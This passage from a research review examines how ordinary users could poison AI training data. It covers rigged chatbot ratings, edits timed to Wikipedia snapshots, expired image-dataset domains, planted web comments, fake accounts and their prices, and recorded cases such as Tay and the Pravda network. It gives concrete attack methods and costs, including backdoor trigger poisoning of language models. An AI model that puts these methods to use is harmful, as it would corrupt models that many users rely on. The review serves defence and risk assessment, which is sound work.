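where *f* is the frequency of mentions and *r* is now the poison rate. Each additional percentage point of poison makes mentions about four times as frequent. A poison rate of 0.1%, however, raises them by only about 15%, from roughly 0.06% of answers to 0.07%.

The effect also depends on which ratings the attacker corrupts. In *SAFER* (2025), reversing between 0.5% and 5% of preference labels at random barely changed a reward model, but reversing labels chosen by analysing the model's internal features did much more damage to its judgement of safety. An ordinary user can't see the provider's dataset or carry out this analysis, and giving deliberately wrong ratings without such targeting would probably achieve little.

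### Hundreds of ratings from one account

Hillel and colleagues say a single user could carry out their attack. The work is manageable, since rating 200 answers at one a minute takes less than three and a half hours, but a provider might not use all 200 ratings from one account.

An account that left 200 hearts would be unusual. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. At that rate, an average user would have to receive 200,000 messages to leave 200 hearts. Some people react far more often than others, but a provider could probably set a low limit per account without losing many honest ratings.

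With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings. If the provider also trains on only a random 10% of the ratings, the attacker needs about 400 accounts to get the same number into the training data, and the attack budget must include the price of the extra accounts.

Random sampling reduces the number of poisoned ratings without changing the poison rate. If the provider samples 10% of a pool with 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 honest ones, about ten poisoned ratings remain among 1,000 honest ones. This should weaken the attack if its success depends on the number of poisoned ratings rather than the rate. Hillel and colleagues first report a statistically significant effect at 100 poisoned ratings.

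Providers sometimes oversample rare ratings. Han and colleagues built a dataset of one million examples, 10% of them with a heart, which is about 100 times the natural share. Oversampling helps a reward model learn from a rare signal, but it also increases the influence of anyone who gives hearts dishonestly. Even so, 200 dishonest hearts would be only 0.2% of the 100,000 in the dataset.

Research on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots by users' votes comparing their answers, gives some idea of how limits might work. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes limiting each account's activity, perhaps to the median for ordinary users, so that an attacker has to open more accounts. If most of a chatbot's users never rate its answers, the provider would have to use the median among those who do, because the median among all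 users would be zero.

Discarding suspicious votes can reduce manipulation without stopping it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter of this kind, and the most effective attacks still moved a model up by more than six places. The result shows that dishonest votes are hard to identify, but it does not measure how much damage they would do in training, because these votes change a ranking rather than a model's weights.

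Removing duplicates would help only if the provider looked beyond exact wording, because an attacker can vary the requests without weakening the attack. Hillel and colleagues found that varying them made no significant difference in multiple-choice tests and slightly improved the attack in open-ended ones. A provider could instead group ratings by topic and investigate a sudden cluster of 200 about the same obscure animal.

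It could also discard a rating when the answer mostly repeats a claim from the user's own prompt, because a model can't output an invented fact until someone supplies it. This would discard some honest ratings too, such as those from people who ask a chatbot to correct their writing. Hillel and colleagues tested none of these defences.

### What providers disclose

In its two statements on the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI confirmed that it trains on user ratings but did not disclose the number of ratings, the weight of the new signal or any limit per account. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before future releases. These changes address honest but shortsighted ratings and do not address coordinated manipulation.

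Han and colleagues say that they did no major filtering of the heart data and kept adversarial examples. They had tried removing examples that taught the reward model to penalise appropriate refusals, but this made little difference. They relied instead on a separate reward model for safety, which might penalise dangerous instructions but not necessarily a polite falsehood about a company.

Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major providers about the attack and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. To judge the risk from a single user, outsiders would need to know the most ratings any one account has contributed to a training run, and whether the provider trains on rated answers directly or through a reward model.

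## Measurements on live platforms: access, detection and price

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. A real user has to get it onto a website, hope it stays there until someone collects the data, and pay for any accounts the attack needs. Researchers have measured these steps much less often than they've simulated attacks, partly because testing them properly would mean attacking a live service.

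### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers revert most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers usually train on a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that if a false edit is live when the snapshot software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the website a minute later.

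Snapshots of the English Wikipedia start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in order of their ID numbers, which takes nearly a day. Its speed is almost the same each time, so if it reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about nine hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. From 18 months of edit records, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

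Combining the two, they estimated, without making any edits to test this, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The figure assumes one attempt on every article, so it is easier to read as a 6.5% success rate per edit. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot, and Wikipedia would probably block them long before that. The estimate uses conservative assumptions about timing, so the true rate per edit could be higher, but it leaves out blocks and rate limits. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

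Any user can make a well-timed edit, so an ordinary user could carry out this attack. It is most plausible when the target is an obscure fact that appears in only a few articles.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia's articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect about 89.5% of them. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the study does not report that they adopted either defence.

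### Buying expired domains

Some image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. At July 2023 prices, control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, cost no more than $60 a year. The buyer can't change the captions, which serve as the labels.

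This may be enough for a targeted attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the poisoned images made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

They also bought several expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, and recorded at least ten downloads a month of LAION-400M. They looked for signs of a real attack in that dataset and one other, and found none.

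A person who buys a domain acts as the owner of a website already accepted as a source for the dataset, not as a user with an account. But the purchase requires no special access, and most people can afford $60.

The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, responded by publishing a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. The check blocks the attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring a match would discard more than 60% of the images still available, so some developers may leave the option off. Three datasets released after the attack became public had no hashes.

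### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors leave comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. They copied 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, replaced existing comments in the copies with poisoned ones, and ran the altered pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3.

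| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

About 0.13% of pages therefore ended up in the training set with a poisoned comment. The planted text seems to have had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. The pass rate was 7.2% for pages with their original comments and 5.5% for pages with poisoned ones, a gap that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Using a language model to rewrite the poisoned comments over several rounds did not clearly raise the pass rate.

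Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. But most of those pages have no comments, which an attacker can see before writing anything. About 3.9% of the pages with comments make it through all the later steps, so getting 250 documents into the data would take roughly 6,300 posted comments, which is a lot of work by hand but not for a program.

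The estimate leaves out websites' defences, because the study tested comment posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If spam filters and site owners removed nine in ten of the planted comments, the attacker would need to post about 63,000.

A larger problem is that 250 comments contain far less text than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the documents. Matching that amount would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which would mean posting more than 200,000. No experiment has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor.

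The type of poison also affects how often it survives preprocessing. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, a rare trigger in 6.7%, and a claim that one company was better than another in 65.3%.

They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing such claims. With a poison rate of 0.001%, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, these rates fell to 53.6% and 51.3%. Even this small difference required about 520,000 tokens of poison, equivalent to about 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test.

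Buying advertisements doesn't get an attacker's text into the pages a crawler collects. The archived pages contained more than a million advertising slots but no text advertisements, because browsers load advertisements separately from the page. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, they still found no advertiser's text in the part of the page that a crawler reads.

### Fake activity on shopping and video sites

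Many shops and video sites recommend items that the same people have viewed. A visitor can influence these recommendations by repeatedly viewing a popular item and then the item they want to promote. If 50 people have gone from a camera's page to a certain tripod, 60 fake visits from the camera to a rival tripod could put the rival ahead. As with ratings, an item with a lot of genuine activity is much harder to overtake.

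Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, worked out how to divide a limited number of fake visits among items and showed that the method could change recommendations on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. An earlier live test, *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013), covered YouTube, Amazon and Google search. A web page made its visitor's browser send hidden requests to the target site, so the site recorded interests the visitor did not have. This attack changed what one person saw and used no fake accounts, so it is weaker evidence about poisoning a model that many users share.

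Both tests are now dated, since the sites have had years to replace the systems involved. More recent live tests instead measure whether fake activity stays on a platform. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, runs them regularly. In the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), researchers published 126 posts on seven platforms in late 2025 and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them.

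After four weeks, 43% of the fake engagement remained on X, 56% on YouTube, 70% on VKontakte (a Russian social network), 79% on Facebook, 84% on Instagram and 100% on Bluesky. For TikTok, the report gives 83% in one place and 68% in another.

Buying such engagement takes no skill and little money. In the previous round, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) received about 24,000 likes, comments, shares and views for €58, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The sellers delivered 93% of this engagement within a day.

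A platform can leave a suspicious like on display but exclude it from training, so engagement that remains visible may not have influenced a model. Neither round tested whether the purchases changed anyone's recommendations. Buyers also can't choose what else the sellers' accounts have liked, which matters in collaborative filtering.

### Friend requests from fake accounts

On networks where links need consent, an attacker must get strangers to accept requests. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues measured how often strangers do so in *The Socialbot Network* (2011), running 102 fake Facebook accounts for about eight weeks. Of the first 5,053 people who received a request, 19% accepted. The fake accounts then sent 3,517 requests to friends of those who had accepted, and 59% of these were accepted, presumably because the recipients saw a mutual friend. Facebook blocked only about a fifth of the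 fake accounts.

At those rates, an attacker would have to send about 207 requests to strangers, or 68 to people with a mutual friend, to get the 40 acceptances needed to poison 40 users in the earlier graph example. The fake accounts in the experiment got 3,055 acceptances in total, more than the roughly 2,000 that the attack in *Devil's Hand* needs on its Facebook graph. But that attack needs particular people to accept, whereas the fake accounts could befriend anyone who was willing.

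These results date from when users were less used to fake profiles and Facebook's detection was less developed. The recent NATO tests do not replace them, because the followers bought in those tests are fake accounts.

### What an account costs

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers sell the use of a number to receive these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms.

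COTSI's creators found 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) used four of these for their analysis, although COTSI's *Methodology* page mentions five. A script collects each vendor's prices and stock, and the index averages the prices, weighting each by the number of verifications available. For example, if vendors offer 900 verifications at $0.10 and 100 at $1.00, the average is $0.19.

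The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average account prices for the year to July 2025. The last column shows the cost of 250 accounts, enough to plant 250 documents on a platform that accepts one per account.

| Country of the phone number | Average price | 250 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $20 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $25 |
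| United States | $0.26 | $65 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $810 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,232.50 |

The attacker can live anywhere. A Japanese phone number is worth its price only if the platform treats Japanese accounts differently or, like WhatsApp and Telegram, shows other users where the number comes from. Someone who posts on Facebook can use a number from a country where numbers are cheap, and few readers will notice.

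When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The difference was largely due to the use of virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and block, rather than physical SIM cards. If the vendor charges for failed verifications, 250 working accounts at the US price would cost about $310 at the lower success rate and $72 at the higher.

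The table also leaves out network addresses, time spent making accounts look established, and labour. If opening an account and posting something takes ten minutes, 250 accounts would take nearly 42 hours. At $15 an hour, that labour would cost $625, almost ten times the price of the US phone numbers.

An attacker who can program may avoid much of this labour. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that opened accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. Instagram and X usually required a CAPTCHA, which the researchers could pay another service to solve. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automatically created accounts at once.

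Ready-made accounts can cost less than phone verification, perhaps partly because sellers reuse phone numbers. In late 2025, accounts cost about one euro cent each on Instagram and X, nine cents on Facebook and 72 cents on VKontakte.

### When accounts share a phone number

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, studied how far such sharing lowers an attacker's costs. Suppose a number costs *K* and can verify up to *m* accounts on the same platform, and each account has further costs of *c* that can't be shared. Then *g* accounts cost

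*K* × ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *g* × *c*

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With *K* at $0.26, *c* at $0.05 and a separate number for each account, 250 accounts cost $77.50. If each number can verify five, the attacker buys only 50 numbers and pays $25.50.

Maleki and colleagues used published prices for phone verification and found that assuming one number per account overstated the attacker's cost by 1.6 to 4.3 times. They also cite an older study of Google accounts, in which 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers linked to five or more accounts.

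Limiting each phone number to one account removes the saving from sharing numbers, at no extra cost to an honest person with a single account. The vendors in the Cambridge index already seem to face such limits, since Beckwith (2025), in *New index reveals the economics underlying the online manipulation economy*, reports that each SIM can be used only once per platform. If so, the 250-account totals above need no discount for shared numbers, but a platform with looser rules would be cheaper to attack.

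### How many fake accounts survive

Five weeks after buying engagement, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the 30,011 accounts that had delivered it. On average, platforms had removed 50.4% of them. Their report gives the 2024 average as 13%, although the 2024 report itself gives 15%.

These figures can be used for *q*, the share of accounts that survive until training, in the earlier cost formula. The next table assumes that the operator trains after five weeks and that the attacker needs 250 surviving accounts. It uses the Cambridge index's worldwide average price for each platform, with the Meta figure used for Facebook.

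| Platform | Accounts removed | Accounts to open | Price per verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 1,389 | $0.10 | $139 |
| Facebook | 39% | 410 | $0.08 | $33 |
| Instagram | 22% | 321 | $0.10 | $32 |
| TikTok | 4% | 261 | $0.11 | $29 |

Even on X, phone verification for the whole attack costs less than $150. The extra labour is a bigger burden, since verifying 1,389 accounts at ten minutes each would take more than 230 hours. X also provides the clearest evidence that a platform can detect small purchases of this kind.

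The removal rates are for accounts that sellers use for many customers, and a careful person's own accounts might last longer. The only evidence here from the researchers' own posting accounts is a small test. After two months, Bluesky had removed all four of these accounts and X had removed two of four. The report mentions no removals on the other platforms. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk thought the 2024 experiment largely escaped notice because it was so small, and warned that attackers could split a large campaign into small ones.

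Deleting an account doesn't necessarily remove its influence. VKontakte deleted 96% of the fake accounts in 2025, the highest share of any platform, but left 70% of their engagement in place. If a platform trains on stored likes without checking whether the accounts behind them still exist, deleting those accounts will not protect the model.

### Making each account cost more or count for less

Checking identity documents raises the price far more than checking phone numbers. *SoK* (2023), which examines ways to verify that users are real and distinct people, prices a fake identity document at $200. At that price, 250 accounts would cost $50,000 instead of $65. It also considers limiting each home address to about four accounts, enough for a typical family. An attacker would then need 63 addresses, which would cost $94,500 a month at the study's rent of $1,500 each.

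Many honest users would refuse to show a passport to rate a film, so a platform could ask for documents only when someone wants to do more than usual. VKontakte requires government-backed identification from advertisers, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues left it out of their advertising test.

Rate limits force an attacker to use more accounts. In the earlier example of 1,000 fake ratings, cutting the limit from 20 per account to five raises the number of accounts from 50 to 200. Because the costs in the formula multiply, modest defences can be expensive to overcome when combined. With five ratings per account and X's removal rate, the attacker has to open about 1,100 accounts. US phone numbers for that many accounts would cost $289, but fake documents would cost more than $220,000.

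An operator can also give less weight to new accounts. Suppose a rating's weight rises steadily from zero when the account opens to full weight after 180 days. A rating from a nine-day-old account then counts a twentieth as much as one from an established account, so the attacker must open 20 times as many accounts or wait, which gives the platform longer to find them. If X removed 82% of the remaining accounts every five weeks, about 3% would be left after ten weeks, and the attacker would have to open about 7,700 to keep 250. The real removal rate would probably fall over time, because the accounts that are easiest to detect disappear first. Weighting by age does little against someone who buys old accounts, and it makes a recommender slower to learn from genuine new users.

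Platforms can also look for accounts that share a phone number, device, network address or payment card, or that always act at the same time. Linking accounts this way changes the attacker's risk as well as the average cost. If a platform removes 39% of accounts independently, an attacker with 410 can count on keeping about 250. If it can link all 410 and has a 39% chance of finding the group, the attacker will keep either all of them or none, and opening more on the same phone will not help. Keeping the accounts separate requires more phones and network addresses, which makes each account more expensive.

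## Recorded attacks and what practitioners report

The public record contains few real poisoning attacks by ordinary users, even though phone verification for hundreds of accounts can cost less than $150. In most of these cases, nobody outside the company concerned knows whether a model learned anything from the attackers.

### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American, on Twitter. Within hours Tay was posting offensive tweets, and Microsoft soon took it offline. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Statt notes in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in detail. Many people held users of the message board 4chan responsible for the attack, which required only Twitter accounts.

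Tay has since become a standard example of data poisoning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that the bot retrained itself on the harmful tweets it received. But Tay would also repeat a phrase if a user asked it to, so a screenshot of a repeated phrase is not evidence that it learned anything. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits the simpler explanation that they asked it to repeat phrases.

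There is some evidence that Tay did learn. eWeek reported that it began by parroting users and ended up generating charged tweets of its own. Tay's website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, claimed that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Neither is conclusive, because a chatbot can write a new offensive sentence without any change to its weights by using the conversation so far as input. The website promised a more personal experience, which Microsoft could have provided by storing notes about each user. Offensive replies to people who had sent Tay nothing offensive would be better evidence, especially if the replies stopped when Microsoft restored an earlier copy of the model.

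### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Any Gmail user can make the same report. The button lets attackers label their own material as good, which most services don't allow. A spammer can send a message to accounts they control and report it as legitimate from each one, supplying both the training example and its label. In the SpamBayes attack, by contrast, the filter learned every attack email as spam.

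Bursztein wrote as a member of Google's anti-abuse team, so this is first-hand evidence that the attempts happened. He did not say how many accounts or reports were involved, or whether the filter changed.

He did recommend three safeguards:

- Limit the share of the training data that a small group of users or network addresses can supply.
- Run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and look for large differences.
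- Launch the new filter only if it correctly classifies a curated set of known attacks and normal messages.

One way to apply the first safeguard is to give less weight to each further report from the same account. If the *n*th report counted 1/*n*, for example, 1,000 reports from one account would count as about 7.5 reports. The other two safeguards should catch a broad change in the filter, but they could miss a change that affects only one spammer's messages.

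Bursztein also describes a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. They used ordinary accounts and added false data. But a lower average rating can by itself lower an app's ranking, so the attack may not have involved a trained model.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats the network as a case of state-level poisoning. The primer describes how the network places manipulated content in open sources, including Wikipedia editions in several languages, where developers may collect it for training or chatbots may retrieve it. Anyone can publish a website or edit Wikipedia, but few individuals could do so on this scale.

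Audits in 2025 found the network's claims in chatbots' answers. Critics replied that the chatbots had retrieved the network's pages while answering questions that few better sources covered.

The audits are good evidence that the claims reached users but weak evidence about training, because an answer alone does not show where it came from. The critics also have a simpler explanation, which is that a chatbot searching the web for an obscure invented claim may find only the pages where it originated.

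Researchers could test this explanation by asking a model about claims that the network first published after the model's training data ended. If the model repeats those claims, it must have retrieved them. For older claims, researchers could switch web search off, although the model might have learned those claims from other sites.

### Poison for AI crawlers in 2026

In January 2026, a group of AI industry workers launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to add links that send AI crawlers to poisoned data. The main report, The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, relies on an anonymous source who works for a major US technology company. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the campaign aims to make models less accurate. Supporters need a website, which anyone can set up, rather than a user account.

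The Register reports that Anthropic's research on data poisoning inspired the campaign, apparently the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues. That study gives little support to the campaign's aim, because its backdoor took effect only after a trigger. Making a model worse in ordinary use probably requires poisoning a much larger share of the training data.

Other website owners use iocaine, a free program that generates nonsense for crawlers to collect. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) explains that crawlers sometimes overload websites, and that iocaine's developers hope to make scraping unprofitable. Iocaine could do this without affecting any model, because a company that filters out the nonsense before training has still paid to collect it.

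These projects are part of a wider movement. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the internet with misleading text and artists who use Nightshade to make their images harder for models to learn from. No developer is publicly known to have traced a fault in a commercial model to any of these efforts.

In a much smaller test, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website that falsely ranked its author first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and other leading chatbots repeated the claim, although Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots had probably retrieved the page, since a day is almost certainly too short for it to influence a newly trained model. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents the test as an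 attack on training data.

### Two cases from a survey

Some attacks are known only from anonymous survey answers. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those five attacks were poisoning.

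One of the two wrote only about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that employees labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

The next table compares the cases.

| Case | Who acted | Access | Training data changed? | Model changed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users, perhaps from 4chan | Ordinary accounts | Unclear | Unclear | Public tweets and a brief company statement |
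| Gmail, 2017–18 | Organised spammers | "Not spam" reports | Attempted; result undisclosed | Undisclosed | First-hand, but with few figures |
| Pravda network, up to 2025 | Pro-Russian websites | Own sites and Wikipedia edits | Possibly | Not shown | Audits of chatbot answers |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Anonymous AI workers and website owners | Own sites | Unknown | Not shown | Mostly the organisers' own account |
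| Iocaine, 2026 | Website owners | Own sites | Unknown | Not shown | The software exists; its effect on models is unknown |
| Hot-dog page, 2026 | One journalist | One web page | Probably not within the day | Almost certainly not within the day | Direct test of several chatbots |
| Labelling sabotage, by 2022 | A partner company's staff | Insider | Yes, according to a respondent | Yes, according to a respondent | One anonymous answer |

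The only specific report of damage to a model involves insiders, who had more access than any user.

### Why so few cases are known

Published lists can make the record look longer than it is. Hershkovitz gives four representative real-world cases, but only Tay and the Pravda network are recorded attacks. The other two are research, namely the work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION and a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

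Real attacks may go unnoticed. Targeted attacks barely affect overall accuracy, a user who receives the attacker's answer may take it for an ordinary mistake, and the attacker has good reason to stay quiet.

A company that does notice an attack also has reasons not to disclose it. Customers may lose confidence, and other attackers may learn what works. Bursztein advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible, which may be why he described the attempts on Gmail but not their effect.

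It can also be hard to tell an attack from an accident. A respondent to the 2022 survey described a model that got worse after one family of malware became too common in its training data. This resembled poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Even when manipulation is obvious, the person who seems to benefit may be innocent. Bursztein reports that attackers have often used fake activity to promote other people's legitimate content, either to hide their own content or to get the owners penalised.

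Finally, attackers may have easier options that don't require waiting for a training run. A spammer can reword a message until it gets past the filter, and someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can publish a page for it to retrieve.

The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks. If companies notice one attack in ten and disclose one in ten of those, each public case corresponds to about 100 attacks. If they notice half and disclose half of those, it corresponds to about four. Nobody has measured either rate, so a short list of cases isn't evidence that models are safe or that attackers have secretly corrupted them. Searching the data directly is more informative, but Carlini and colleagues did so and found no attack.

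### What practitioners worry about

Surveys offer another way to estimate the risk, although most of them measure concern. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They asked each organisation to choose the attack on machine learning that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, and four chose backdoors. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

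Only five of these organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, suggest that poisoning may have ranked first among their concerns because Tay was so well known. One financial company said it feared an attack like the one on Tay. The industry's main worry may therefore stem partly from a case in which the model may have learned nothing.

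In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents named their most pressing security challenges before seeing any mention of a particular attack. They mentioned poisoning seven times, more than any other attack on machine learning, but conventional security problems 35 times. When poisoning was later described to them, those who called it irrelevant most often gave the reason that outsiders could not reach the training data.

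### How often outsiders can reach the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examined that claim in a second survey, which 271 practitioners answered between April and July 2023. Each answered questions about one AI project, including who could access its training data, who could send it inputs, and how much of its training data came from public sources.

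Only 6.6% of survey participants, or about 18 people, said third parties could access the training data, while 71.6% said it was not accessible. The rest reported controlled access or did not answer.

An attacker who wants to use a backdoor must also be able to put the trigger into a live input. When Grosse and colleagues added this condition, the share fell to 4.7%, or about 13 people. This condition excluded only about five projects, so the figure is low mainly because few projects had open training data.

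Many more projects accepted inputs from outsiders. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let third parties send inputs and see the results but not access the training data or the model. A company might, for example, let anyone upload a photograph for classification but train the classifier only on pictures taken by its own staff. An outsider could then upload a photograph containing a trigger but could not train the classifier to respond to it.

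Grosse and colleagues compared published attacks with the share of training data that practitioners took from public sources. About a fifth of the practitioners did not answer the question about this share.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this share | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Practitioners who took this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
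| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Less than 10.7% |
| More than 30% | 3 | – | Less than 30.3% |

The last two figures are upper limits because the answer options did not match the ranges in the papers. In most papers, the attack altered 10% to 30% of the data, while practitioners tended to use either little public data or a lot.

Even this comparison makes the papers' attack budgets look more realistic than they are, because one attacker rarely controls all of a project's public sources. Suppose a company trains on one million examples and takes 20% of them from the web. Someone who wrote one in 1,000 of those web examples would control 200, or 0.02% of the total. To match a paper that alters 10% of the data, the same person would need to control 100,000. The papers in the comparison mostly concern images, and the more recent studies of language models used much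 smaller shares.

The survey question was about access to training data, not the ability to change it. Third parties may be able to download a dataset they cannot edit. Conversely, a shop that trains a recommender on customers' ratings might call its data inaccessible because outsiders can't open the database, even though every customer can add to it. The 6.6% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the share of projects an outsider could poison.

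A project with closed data can also be poisoned through a model trained elsewhere. Of the practitioners, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. If the original developer trained on a poisoned web page, a company that fine-tunes the model may receive the backdoor even if no outsider has touched the company's own data.

### Newer surveys and their limits

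In a 2025 survey by IO, a company that sells a compliance platform, 26% of 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. That share is much higher than in the 2022 survey, where two of 139 practitioners (1.4%) described a case of poisoning.

The two figures do not measure the same thing, though attacks may have become more common. When asked to describe what had happened, 19 of the 24 people who reported a circumvention in the 2022 survey described something else or gave too little detail. Six of them described data breaches. Some of the managers in IO's survey may have made similar mistakes, and a company that sells security products benefits from an alarming result.

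Concern about poisoning does not seem to have risen to match. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reports a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10% of respondents named data poisoning as a concern and 52% named data exposure. These figures do not prove that concern has fallen since 2020, because Siva Kumar and colleagues asked only about attacks on machine learning.

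All of these surveys depend on what respondents know. In a 2026 poll described in ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, 35% of organisations could not say whether they had suffered an AI-powered cyberattack. The poll covered attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI, but poisoning is probably at least as hard to notice.

The results also depend on who answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed no start-ups, and 22 of their 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Both surveys by Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers, largely through online communities and direct messages. The survey by Kakkad and colleagues had only 12 participants, too few to estimate how common attacks are. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine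 learning made no clear difference. A survey of security staff may therefore report more concern than a survey of the people who build the models.

The more detailed surveys are also old. The 2020 and 2022 studies came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey was done within months of its release. Grosse and colleagues left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Many companies now build products on language models that another company trained partly on the public web, and may not know whose pages were in the training data.
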